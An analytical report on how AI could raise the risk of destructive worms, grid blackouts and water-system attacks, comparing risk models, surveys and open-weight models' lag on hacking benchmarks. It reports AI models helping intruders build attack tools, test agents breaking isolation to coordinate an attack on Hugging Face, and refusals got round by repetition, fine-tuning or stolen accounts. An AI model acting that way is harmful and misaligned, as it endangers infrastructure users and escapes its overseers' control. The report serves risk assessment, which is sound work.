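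An unknown author released the EternalRocks worm about a month after the leak of stolen NSA hacking tools. It used seven of the tools, while WannaCry used two. It carried nothing destructive, and its author shut it down within weeks after the press noticed it. If the author worked alone, at least one individual could build a complex worm that quickly and chose not to do damage with it.

An AI system that can write elite exploits would probably make the rest of an attack easier too, because both depend on general programming ability. In Monterrey, Claude wrote and repaired a 17,000-line attack program for the intruder.

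A worm may also not need an elite exploit. Reviewers suggested to Halstead and Righetti that attackers could combine several weaker exploits, infect people who visit popular websites, or build a worm that rewrites itself to get around defences. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that adapts as it spreads. Unlike earlier worms, it does not depend on a single weakness, according to Scientific American. The team warned of enormous risks to water, energy and health care, but the prototype ran only in an isolated virtual environment, which is weak evidence of how it would perform against a real company's defences. If such worms work outside the laboratory, a test for elite exploits could miss the point at which the danger rises.

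### Who would want to release one

Early worms were often the work of lone hackers. Of the 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023 in researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset, eight certainly or probably came from individuals. ILOVEYOU, released in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks of work and infected about 50 million computers. Attacks like this became rare after Microsoft introduced better email filtering and automatic patching. Halstead and Righetti conclude that lone hackers lost the ability to launch them rather than the desire.

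That conclusion is reasonable for worms in general, but weaker for destructive ones. Only four of the 17 worms damaged data directly, including WannaCry and NotPetya. Many of the others clogged networks or sent spam, and some of their creators seem mainly to have wanted to show off. A person willing to cause a nuisance may not be willing to wipe a hospital's records. The high willingness figures for OC1 and OC2 therefore depend heavily on there being tens of thousands of people, of whom only one needs to be willing.

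Criminals who want money have good reasons not to use worms. Extorting thousands of small victims takes more negotiation than extorting a few rich ones, and a widespread worm attracts police in many countries. The gang behind Conficker infected about 10 million computers in 2008 but never used them for a major attack because the worm drew so much attention. The WannaCry worm's ransom accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korea took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted theft.

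Ransomware gangs' fear of arrest gives infrastructure some protection. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of DarkSide after the gang's attack on Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic dispute with the United States. BlackMatter, another ransomware gang, avoids certain sectors to reduce this risk. But gangs can misjudge the consequences of an attack, and the same fear doesn't restrain terrorists, whom RAND also places at OC3. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major destructive worm.

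Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, often want the attention that criminals avoid. One drawback of a worm for them is that it may also hit people on their own side. Defacing a website or interfering with a particular country's water plants lets them target their protest more precisely, so an analyst should not apply an estimate of their willingness to release a worm to other kinds of attack.

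A state that releases a destructive worm risks retaliation, damage to its own economy and the loss of an exploit it could have used for spying, which other states tolerate more readily. NotPetya caused significant damage in Russia, and no comparable Russian worm has been reported since. These deterrents weaken in wartime. Halstead and Righetti combine a 0.4–4% annual chance of war between the most capable states with a 20–50% chance that one of them would then use a destructive worm, which gives a 0.1–2% chance of both each year. North Korea is harder to deter because it is already under heavy sanctions and has few internet-facing systems of its own.

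AI could also change attackers' willingness, which is separate from capability in the formula. If states have held back partly because elite exploits were too valuable to waste, a plentiful supply would remove that reason, though they would still fear retaliation.

### What happens if AI supplies the exploit

Halstead and Righetti estimate that AI would cause an extra $1–10 billion in damage a year if it let a quarter of OC2 actors write elite exploits, a scenario they call "Elite Exploit Uplift."

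Respondents were also asked to estimate the overall risk directly, without breaking it into parts. A direct estimate can account for routes to disaster that the model leaves out.

| Direct estimate for 2026 | No further progress in AI | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |
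| Expected damage from all destructive worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The expected totals look too high. Two worms each caused at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which implies about a 13% chance of such a worm each year and average damage on the order of $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' baselines of $10–15 billion implausible and give them less weight.

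Extreme outcomes probably explain much of the difference. In the baseline, the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in damage. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total, and people cannot reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

The ratios agree better than the levels, since all four rows show a rise of three to five times. However, every respondent had read a 16-page summary of the study's research, without its estimates. The agreement may partly reflect this shared briefing, so it is weaker confirmation than four independent estimates would be.

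### A survey of four experts

Thirty-three people were invited, and participants received about $700 on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave, in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered the second, in December and January. The expert figures for skill and willingness come from the second wave, so one expert changing an answer could move them a lot.

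Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss and revise their answers. Halstead and Righetti also moved their own estimates of skill towards the survey's wherever the evidence was ambiguous, as it was for OC3, so agreement between their estimates and the survey's on those points is not independent support.

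People disagreed most about willingness. For every level, individual answers ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%. This disagreement has a large effect on the estimated risk. With each group's medians in the formula, the baseline chance of a major worm is about 4% a year for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Multiplying medians is crude, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

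Most of the experts' 38% comes from their estimate of a 35% chance that at least one of the five most capable states would release a destructive worm in a given year. Such states have probably been able to do so since 1998, and NotPetya is the only recorded case. The experts may have expected more wars, but 35% is hard to reconcile with that history. The superforecasters' 26% comes mainly from criminal groups and less powerful states. They put the willingness of OC3 groups at 90%, compared with the paper's estimate of 4%.

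The disagreement over which attackers pose the most danger also affects estimates of how much AI adds to the risk. If the danger comes mainly from powerful states, an AI that writes exploits adds little, because those states can write their own. If it comes mainly from individuals, the same AI could cause most of the risk.

### Counting the people

The model accounts for the number of attackers only through willingness, defined as the chance that at least one actor in the class would attack. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti write that a separate parameter might have been better.

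An example with invented inputs shows what the extra parameter does. Suppose there are 30,000 hackers at OC2 and AI enables a quarter of them, 7,500 people, to write an elite exploit. If a share w of them is willing to use it, and each decides independently, then:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − w)^7,500

| Share willing | Expected attackers out of 7,500 | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance if only 8% can also build the rest |
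|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 99.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.75 | 53% | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.075 | 7% | 0.6% |

The last column uses the paper's estimate that an OC2 hacker has an 8% chance of being able to build the rest of the worm, which leaves 600 capable people. An attempt by one of them can still fail or do little damage.

Nobody has measured the willing share, and the table shows how much the risk depends on it. Past worms give a rough estimate. Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers released about one worm a year that was intended to do damage. If about 30,000 people had the skill at the time, which is a guess, then 1 in 30,000 of them released such a worm each year. Applied to 7,500 people, that rate gives a 22% chance of at least one attempt each year. The true figure could be lower, since most of the early worms did not destroy data.

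The example also assumes that people succeed or fail independently, whereas Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class has the same ability. Under their assumption, 8% means an 8% chance that all 30,000 hackers could build the rest and a 92% chance that none could. The truth is probably in between, because people using the same AI system will tend to get stuck at the same step but differ in skill and persistence. An analyst who reads a test result as "a quarter of users succeed" should keep it as a share of people, because converting it to a 25% chance that the whole class can succeed ignores how the number of attackers affects the risk.

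### Attackers who need no elite exploit

Recent attacks on operational technology (OT) provide evidence about attackers' skill that doesn't come from a survey, and they suggest a different bottleneck from the one for worms. Groups linked to Iran have got into water controllers by using default passwords or the manufacturers' own software. Many OC1 hobbyists could probably do the same, but US agencies have mostly traced such intrusions to groups with a political purpose. Motive may therefore limit the number of attacks on exposed controllers more than skill does.

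Skill still limits the harm. A better exploit would not have helped the authors of ZionSiphon, whose code never altered the chemical dosing.

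## Why would a national blackout be so hard to cause?

To cause a long blackout across a large part of the United States, attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, according to GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which examines a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. GovAI thinks attackers are limited by their capacity to organise this, rather than by the lack of any single capability. By contrast, a worm spreads by itself, so an AI system that supplied one rare exploit could make a major worm attack much more likely.

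### How a grid stays in balance

Power stations have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using, because a grid stores very little. The frequency of the current, which should be 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, shows whether supply matches demand. It falls when demand exceeds supply, because the extra load slows the generators, and rises when there is too much supply and they speed up.

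Operators correct small deviations in grid frequency all the time. After a larger loss of supply, they cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025), a study of cyberattacks on European power, puts the threshold for this at 49.5 Hz. Below 47.5 Hz or above 52 Hz, large power stations disconnect automatically to protect their machinery.

Automatic disconnection protects each station but can endanger the grid. If one station drops out because the frequency is too low, the frequency falls further and may push the next station past its limit. This is a cascading failure, in which parts of the system fail one after another and operators can't contain the spread. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that cascades can cross a grid in seconds. To prevent them, operators can start up spare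 power stations, stop exports, ask neighbouring grids for help and cut off customers.

The United States has three main grids: Eastern, Western and Texas. Blacking out the whole country would therefore require all three to collapse. GovAI's scenario is smaller, affecting 100 million people, less than a third of the population.

### Why the power usually comes back within a day

The devices that disconnect equipment during a cascade also protect it from serious damage, so most power stations and lines are intact after a blackout and operators can bring them back in stages. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), a preliminary analysis written in two weeks, says that operators can usually fix a cascading blackout within 24 hours. Coal and other steam plants need about 18 to 24 hours to restart, while wind, solar and most gas plants, which make up roughly 60% of American capacity, need much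 less.

A grid takes longer to restart than its fastest power stations, because operators have to rebuild it piece by piece and keep supply and demand equal in each piece. Even so, the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 ended within about ten hours in most places, according to *Nine Days From The Dark* (Walter, 2026). Spain had lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, nearly 60% of its demand, within seconds, and some 60 million people lost power. European grid operators blamed a combination of technical problems, and nobody had attacked the grid.

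Recovery takes much longer if equipment is damaged. Manufacturers build large transformers and generators for a particular site, and a replacement can take months. The National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption* adds that operators may have lost the instruments they use to find what is broken, or may have working instruments but too few spare parts.

Stockton worries most that an enemy would keep attacking while operators tried to restore power, and could delay them for weeks. He is describing a war with China in which drones and other physical weapons would hit the grid along with cyberattacks, so "weeks" is not an estimate of the delay hackers could cause alone. The American power industry rehearsed its response to a combined attack of this kind in November 2025, but according to Walter the exercise did not produce an estimate of how long restoration would take.

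### A hundred million people for a week

GovAI estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. It calls this four orders of magnitude (roughly 10,000 times) more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The Ukrainian attack of December 2015, which cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours, allows a check:

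GovAI's scenario: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers × 1 to 6 hours = 225,000 to 1.35 million customer-hours

The scenario is about 12,000 to 75,000 times as large, but one customer is usually a whole household or business. If each customer represents 2.5 people, the ratio falls to about 5,000 to 30,000, which still supports GovAI's claim.

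A more recent attack could narrow the gap. Georgia Tech attributes the January 2026 blackout in Caracas, during the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, to the manipulation of industrial control systems. If the blackout had left two million people without power for ten hours (figures invented for illustration), GovAI's scenario would be only about 840 times as large. But the attacker would have been a leading military power conducting an armed operation, so the case is weak evidence of what criminals or lone hackers could do.

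GovAI's dollar figure is also similar, per person per day, to the cost of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, before adjusting for inflation. GovAI's numbers work out to $1,000 per person for the week, or about $140 a day. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost about $6 billion, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is grid resilience possible in the hyperscale era?*. That is $120 per person for an outage that lasted a day or two for most of them.

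However, a week without power may cost more than seven times as much as a day, because food spoils, backup generators run out of fuel and water systems lose pressure. If the average cost were $300 per person per day, 100 million people would lose $100 billion in a little over three days. Attackers would then have to keep the power off for about half as long as GovAI assumes, still far longer than the blackout in Spain.

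### Two ways to keep the power off

GovAI considers two ways of causing such a long blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascade and then keep operators from restoring power.

Switching off substations would not be enough by itself to cause a national blackout. In the larger of Murray and colleagues' two grid scenarios, attackers open breakers at about 30 substations and cut off around a million customers, or perhaps 2.5 million people. At that rate, reaching 100 million people would take about 1,200 substations. A cascade requires fewer targets because failures spread by themselves, but it leaves most equipment ready to restart.

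Damaging equipment would prevent a quick restart, but it is much harder than switching the equipment off. Tomes reports that experts disagree about whether hackers could destroy a generator. Engineers wrecked one in a US government test in 2007, but they had turned off its protective equipment beforehand. Real attackers would have to defeat that protection unnoticed, at enough sites that the grid's reserves could not cover the loss.

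Keeping an undamaged grid down may require less engineering knowledge, but the attackers would have to keep their access while operators and investigators searched for them. The operators' caution might help the attackers, as Tomes illustrates with the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. Grid operators who don't understand what has failed may also hesitate to reconnect equipment for fear of damaging it.

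Both approaches need people who can break into corporate networks, people who know the control equipment, and power engineers who can work out which losses would bring down a region's grid. The attackers must also stay hidden for months while utilities replace passwords and patch software, and then act everywhere at once. AI that excelled at only one of these jobs would leave the others undone, so GovAI finds no single narrow technical bottleneck. For the same reason, a high score on an exploit-writing test would be weaker evidence of a threat to the grid than of a threat from worms.

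More targets also mean more chances to be caught. Suppose the defenders at each site independently have a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion and warning the whole industry.

| Sites entered | Chance that nobody raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 2% |

The 2% figure is invented, and a discovery at one company may not lead to a useful warning elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in 2017 that utilities were only beginning to share such data with each other, and that security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable attacker. Such an attacker may well get past any one utility's defences, but an attack on the scale of GovAI's scenario has to get past many utilities without any of them alerting the rest.

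### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

Coordination has traditionally required people, and AI agents can substitute for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI programs could attack multiple targets at once and let individuals cause disruption that only governments could cause before. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. If these papers are right, the constraint GovAI identified may disappear quickly.

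Some evidence from 2026 supports them. RAND's agents cheaply solved challenges that had defeated people with some training, and Mythos Preview sometimes finished AISI's simulated attack on an industrial system. An attacker could run hundreds of copies of such a model around the clock without paying salaries.

The clearest evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

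However, those agents attacked a single technology company, not a hundred power stations with different equipment. When the GTG-1002 spies used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Later models would probably do better, but nobody has published a test in which agents must keep access to dozens of defended networks and act on all of them together.

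The water attacks of July 2026 are a stronger challenge to GovAI's argument. Attackers hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota within two days, apparently without advanced tools. They could do this because the controllers were similar and open to the internet. Shared equipment helps attackers on the grid too. Tomes notes that one flaw can affect devices at many utilities, so breaking into fifty generators takes much less than fifty times the effort of breaking into one. But the Minnesota water systems were separate, so the attackers did not need them to fail in any particular combination, and damage in one town did not worsen damage in another.

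How much agents help depends on whether the attacker can afford to fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that a low success rate hardly matters if attempts are cheap enough. Its attackers are criminals after money, who can move on to another victim. Suppose that an agent gets into any given utility one time in ten, and that the attacker sends agents to 50 utilities:

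chance of getting into at least one = 1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

expected number of successes = 50 × 0.1 = 5

Breaching 5 of 50 utilities would be a good result for an extortionist, but an attacker who needs 30 of them for a regional collapse would have almost no chance at that success rate. The 45 failed attempts might also alert the industry. More agents could try more utilities, but they would be easier to detect. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so its results do not show whether agents can stay hidden.

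In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) also describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and writes that they help with recovery. An AI agent cannot stop a crew from driving to a substation and closing a breaker by hand, as crews did in Ukraine. Lohn warns that this protection will weaken if utilities hand more of their operations to AI.

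Agents therefore probably loosen the constraint without removing it. They can do much of the work of scouting networks, writing tools and adapting those tools to each network. They help much less with staying undetected for months, and there is little evidence about how well they can plan the failure of a grid they have never been able to experiment on. GovAI expects that an AI system able to do all of this for an unskilled user would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, compares AI that could carry out an entire attack on infrastructure to a superweapon. By GovAI's reasoning, that comparison suits an AI that can coordinate hundreds of attacks much better than it suits one that can shut down a single plant.

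For the most capable states, the extra labour may matter less. GovAI thinks they may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, and that fear of retaliation holds them back outside active conflict. In March 2026, a US energy official said the threat to the grid was intensifying, although the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

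### What other estimates assume

In the best-known scenario, from a 2015 study by Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, hackers damage 50 large generators and black out 15 states and Washington DC, leaving 93 million people without power (Fortune, 2015). Security researchers and insurers still cite the study, but its damage estimates are higher than GovAI's for a blackout of similar size. The estimates also differ on how many targets attackers would have to hit.

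| Scenario | What the attackers disable | People affected | Damage | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Dozens to hundreds of targets | About 100 million for a week | $100 billion | Attackers damage enough equipment or keep operators from restarting |
| Lloyd's, 2015 | 50 generators, or 100 in the extreme version | 93 million for about four days in the milder version | $243 billion, or $1 trillion | Losing a tenth of capacity brings down the rest, and recovery is slow |
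| Tomes | About 400 generators | Half the eastern grid's supply lost for more than a day | Over $100 billion if the outage lasts for weeks | Undamaged power stations restart within a day |
| Centrii | About 1,500 grid batteries in Texas | Up to 30 million | $12–65 billion | Losing 5.4% of the batteries is enough to destabilise the grid |

Lloyd's and GovAI's estimates differ largely because they count different losses. At GovAI's implied rate of $140 per person per day, 93 million people without power for four days would lose about $52 billion. Lloyd's figure is $243 billion, which includes effects on the wider economy over five years. In a version of Lloyd's scenario with slower recovery, which Tomes describes, these effects account for most of the $544 billion total, and direct losses for only $130 billion.

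Tomes accepts the cost estimates as a starting point but disputes the recovery times. If attackers destroyed 10% of generating capacity, he argues, operators could bring most of the remaining 90% back within a day. To keep half the supply off for longer, attackers would have to damage 50–60% of capacity, or about 400 generators. He agrees that frightened operators might delay restarting, as Lloyd's assumed, but thinks they would not do so for weeks without further attacks. His recovery estimate may be too optimistic because it is based on how fast individual stations restart. He thanks Luca Righetti, co-author of GovAI's study of worms, for advice, so his analysis is not wholly independent of GovAI.

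There is little evidence for either estimate of how likely such an attack is. Fortune reports a benchmark of one in 200 years for the Lloyd's scenario, but this may be a planning standard rather than a forecast, since insurers commonly plan for losses that rare. Tomes guessed in 2024, long before AI could write sophisticated exploits, that the chance is 0.1–1% a year. For a $100 billion attack, that means expected damage of $100 million to $1 billion a year, which is less than the $1.7 billion a year that the worm model gives for a $40 billion attack.

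The estimate for Texas comes from Centrii, a company that assesses cyber risks for owners of energy infrastructure. According to Batteries International, Centrii claims that securing the Texan fleet would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion, much less than the $12–65 billion that a blackout might cost. This comparison leaves out how likely the attack is. On Centrii's figures, the work would pay for itself only if it reduced the chance of the attack over the life of the batteries by at least 1 to 23 percentage points, depending on the true costs.

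The damage estimate also depends on a long outage. At $140 per person per day, 30 million people would have to be without power for three to fifteen days to lose that much. An attack through the batteries might start a cascade, but to support a longer outage, Centrii would have to explain why the rest of the power stations stayed off. On the other hand, an attacker may not need 1,500 break-ins to control 1,500 batteries, because one company may control many of them remotely.

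Carnegie Mellon University researchers warn that many studies of attacks on grids use artificial or outdated models that miss the resilience of real grids, which would make the attacks look too easy. But they also point out that most studies assume normal conditions, while grids are often most vulnerable under stress. An attack during a heatwave, when grids have little spare capacity, might need to hit fewer targets than in any of these scenarios.

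### Why smaller attacks deserve more attention

GovAI finds attacks on the grid that cause $10 billion in losses "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be more useful for setting capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which developers must take precautions. One reason may be that a one-day blackout could cause losses that large. At $140 per person per day, 70 million people without power for one day would lose about $10 billion, so an attacker who could trigger one very large cascade would not need to destroy transformers or keep operators from restoring power for a week. The accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal left 60 million people without power for ten hours, which at the same rate comes to about $3.5 billion, roughly a third of that amount.

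Preventing a $10 billion attack would also help against a $100 billion one, which begins with the same intrusions. A warning sign set at the $10 billion level should appear earlier, while AI systems still can't organise the rest of the larger attack.

Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, also predicts in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a major attack will hit a few specific targets rather than every sector at once. He said it could be a blackout in a major city or several cities, or the failure of a water utility.

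Attacks on water systems and hospitals require far less coordination than GovAI describes. An intruder who gets into one small waterworks can cause harm there even if attempts against 40 others fail, so agents that succeed only occasionally are already useful for this kind of attack. The harm stays local, and neighbouring hospitals or a full water tower may reduce it, but dollar figures are a poor measure of the remaining harm. Patients can die when a hospital loses its records for a week, yet the loss may add almost nothing to a national damage estimate.

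## How fast do new capabilities reach less skilled attackers?

An AI agent that breaks into only one small waterworks in forty attempts becomes a serious danger when many people have it. At first, only the company that trained the model has it. Estimates of how quickly others catch up often cover only part of the delay, such as how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. An analyst needs the full time until less skilled attackers have the capability, and can estimate it as five separate delays.

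1. **From first ability to restricted access.** A developer finds that a new model can do something dangerous and lets only chosen partners use it. Outsiders can seldom date the start, because the developer decides when to announce it.

2. **From restricted access to public access with safeguards.** In April 2026 this took weeks, because a competitor caught up. Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI scored about level with it. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April.

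3. **From public access to an open-weight model of equal ability.** This is the best-measured delay. For hacking skills, recent estimates run from four to seven months.

4. **From open weights to a packaged tool.** A model has to be connected to software that scans networks, runs commands and keeps track of the results. ARTEX, a free program that does this, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Its author said he meant it for authorised penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network to find its weaknesses.

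5. **From a packaged tool to criminal use.** The FBI says that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, so this took about a month or less.

Attackers do not have to wait for each stage in turn. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT models, and the spies behind GTG-1002 and the Monterrey intruder used proprietary models directly. For each group of attackers, the quickest route counts:

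time until a group has the capability = the shorter of (time to get round a proprietary model's safeguards) and (time to an open-weight equal + time to a usable tool)

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average.

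The estimated lag depends on how Epoch defined "not clearly better." Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). It was still behind Gemini 3 Pro, a model five months older, on the strict rule, but may have caught up on the lenient rule because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

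Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured only hacking skills. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had similar success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months. On the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from these results.

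The headline overstates DeepSeek V4-Pro's ability. On the 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model even at release, so its lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI gives its simulated networks less weight than the short tasks because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But attacks on infrastructure are long, so a threat model for infrastructure should probably give the simulated-network results more weight than AISI does.

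The Epoch and AISI figures also differ in timing. Epoch's period ended before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI measured the lag on the day an open-weight model appeared, when it is shortest, while Epoch's average includes the weeks of waiting for the next one. That difference alone would make AISI's figure lower, but it is no lower than Epoch's, probably because Epoch used a lenient rule and tested general ability.

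Later figures point to a slightly longer lag on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a similar estimate of five to seven months in June, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). The table adds two older estimates of the lag in general ability, from Epoch AI and from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

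| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | General ability, from outside data | 4–8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for models of early to mid-2025 |
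| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking benchmarks, mostly exploits | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show a consistent trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew by a month, AISI's estimate of the lag on hacking shrank, and the rise between July and October may only reflect different tests.

### The lag depends on the skill

GLM-5.3 has caught up in finding flaws but not in exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5:

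| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

The company is unlikely to have invented the last two rows, because they make its own model look worse. Government tests of other models found the same weakness. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American test of Moonshot's next model on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but was significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

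An analyst should therefore use the lag for the attack's bottleneck. For worms, that is the exploit, and the lag is long. Attacks on exposed water controllers need no new exploit, so the open-weight models of 2026 may already be good enough for them.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much weaker the open model is in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on another general index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

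Restricting Mythos gave defenders some months, because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February or earlier, not Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 prompted Uren (2026), a security commentator, to argue in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot, since nobody can now limit such abilities to well-meaning users. This is a reasonable description of where things are heading.

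AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If open-weight models again lag by six to seven months, counting from that December report, one of equal ability would appear by the middle of 2027, or somewhat sooner, since GPT-6 Astra already existed before the test.

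That date is a rough guide at best. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security team, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, which is unusual today.

### What slows misuse of proprietary models

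A company that runs a model on its own servers can hinder attackers in four ways. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor use (often with classifiers, smaller programs that flag suspicious conversations), ban accounts, and limit its most capable models to vetted customers. OpenAI and Anthropic limit theirs by requiring organisations to register, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

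| Barrier | Attackers it mainly stops | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | OC1 hobbyists who ask openly | Requests that hide their purpose or split it into harmless parts |
| Monitoring | OC1 and OC2 attackers who do everything through one service | Spreading the work over several accounts and models |
| Account bans | The same people, after the company has noticed them | New or stolen accounts |
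| Vetted access | Most attackers up to OC3 | Stolen credentials of a vetted customer, or a dishonest employee there |

The middle column is a judgement based on known cases, since nobody has measured which attackers each barrier stops. It fits what Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected, and the refusals in RAND's trial give it some support.

Stolen accounts do the most visible damage to these barriers. On 13 November 2026, Amazon reported that its decoy computers had recorded ARTEX agents searching for the digital keys that give paying customers access to AI models. The thieves used the stolen keys to pay for searches for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays the bill and the AI company's records point to the victim.

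Stealing the weights would remove all four barriers at once, because the thief could run the model on their own machines. States are the most likely to steal them from a well-protected company, though an insider at OC3 might also succeed.

Published cases make the barriers look weaker than they are. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 because the group got past its safeguards for a while, but it would have had nothing to report about people who gave up after a few refusals.

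### Why nobody can recall open weights

Monitoring, classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls the computer on which the model runs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't see how it is used. The downloaded model still refuses requests as it learned to in training, but anyone with the weights can train it further, and AISI notes that this often reverses refusals easily.

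AISI seldom had to go that far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI repeated the request until the model complied. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting.

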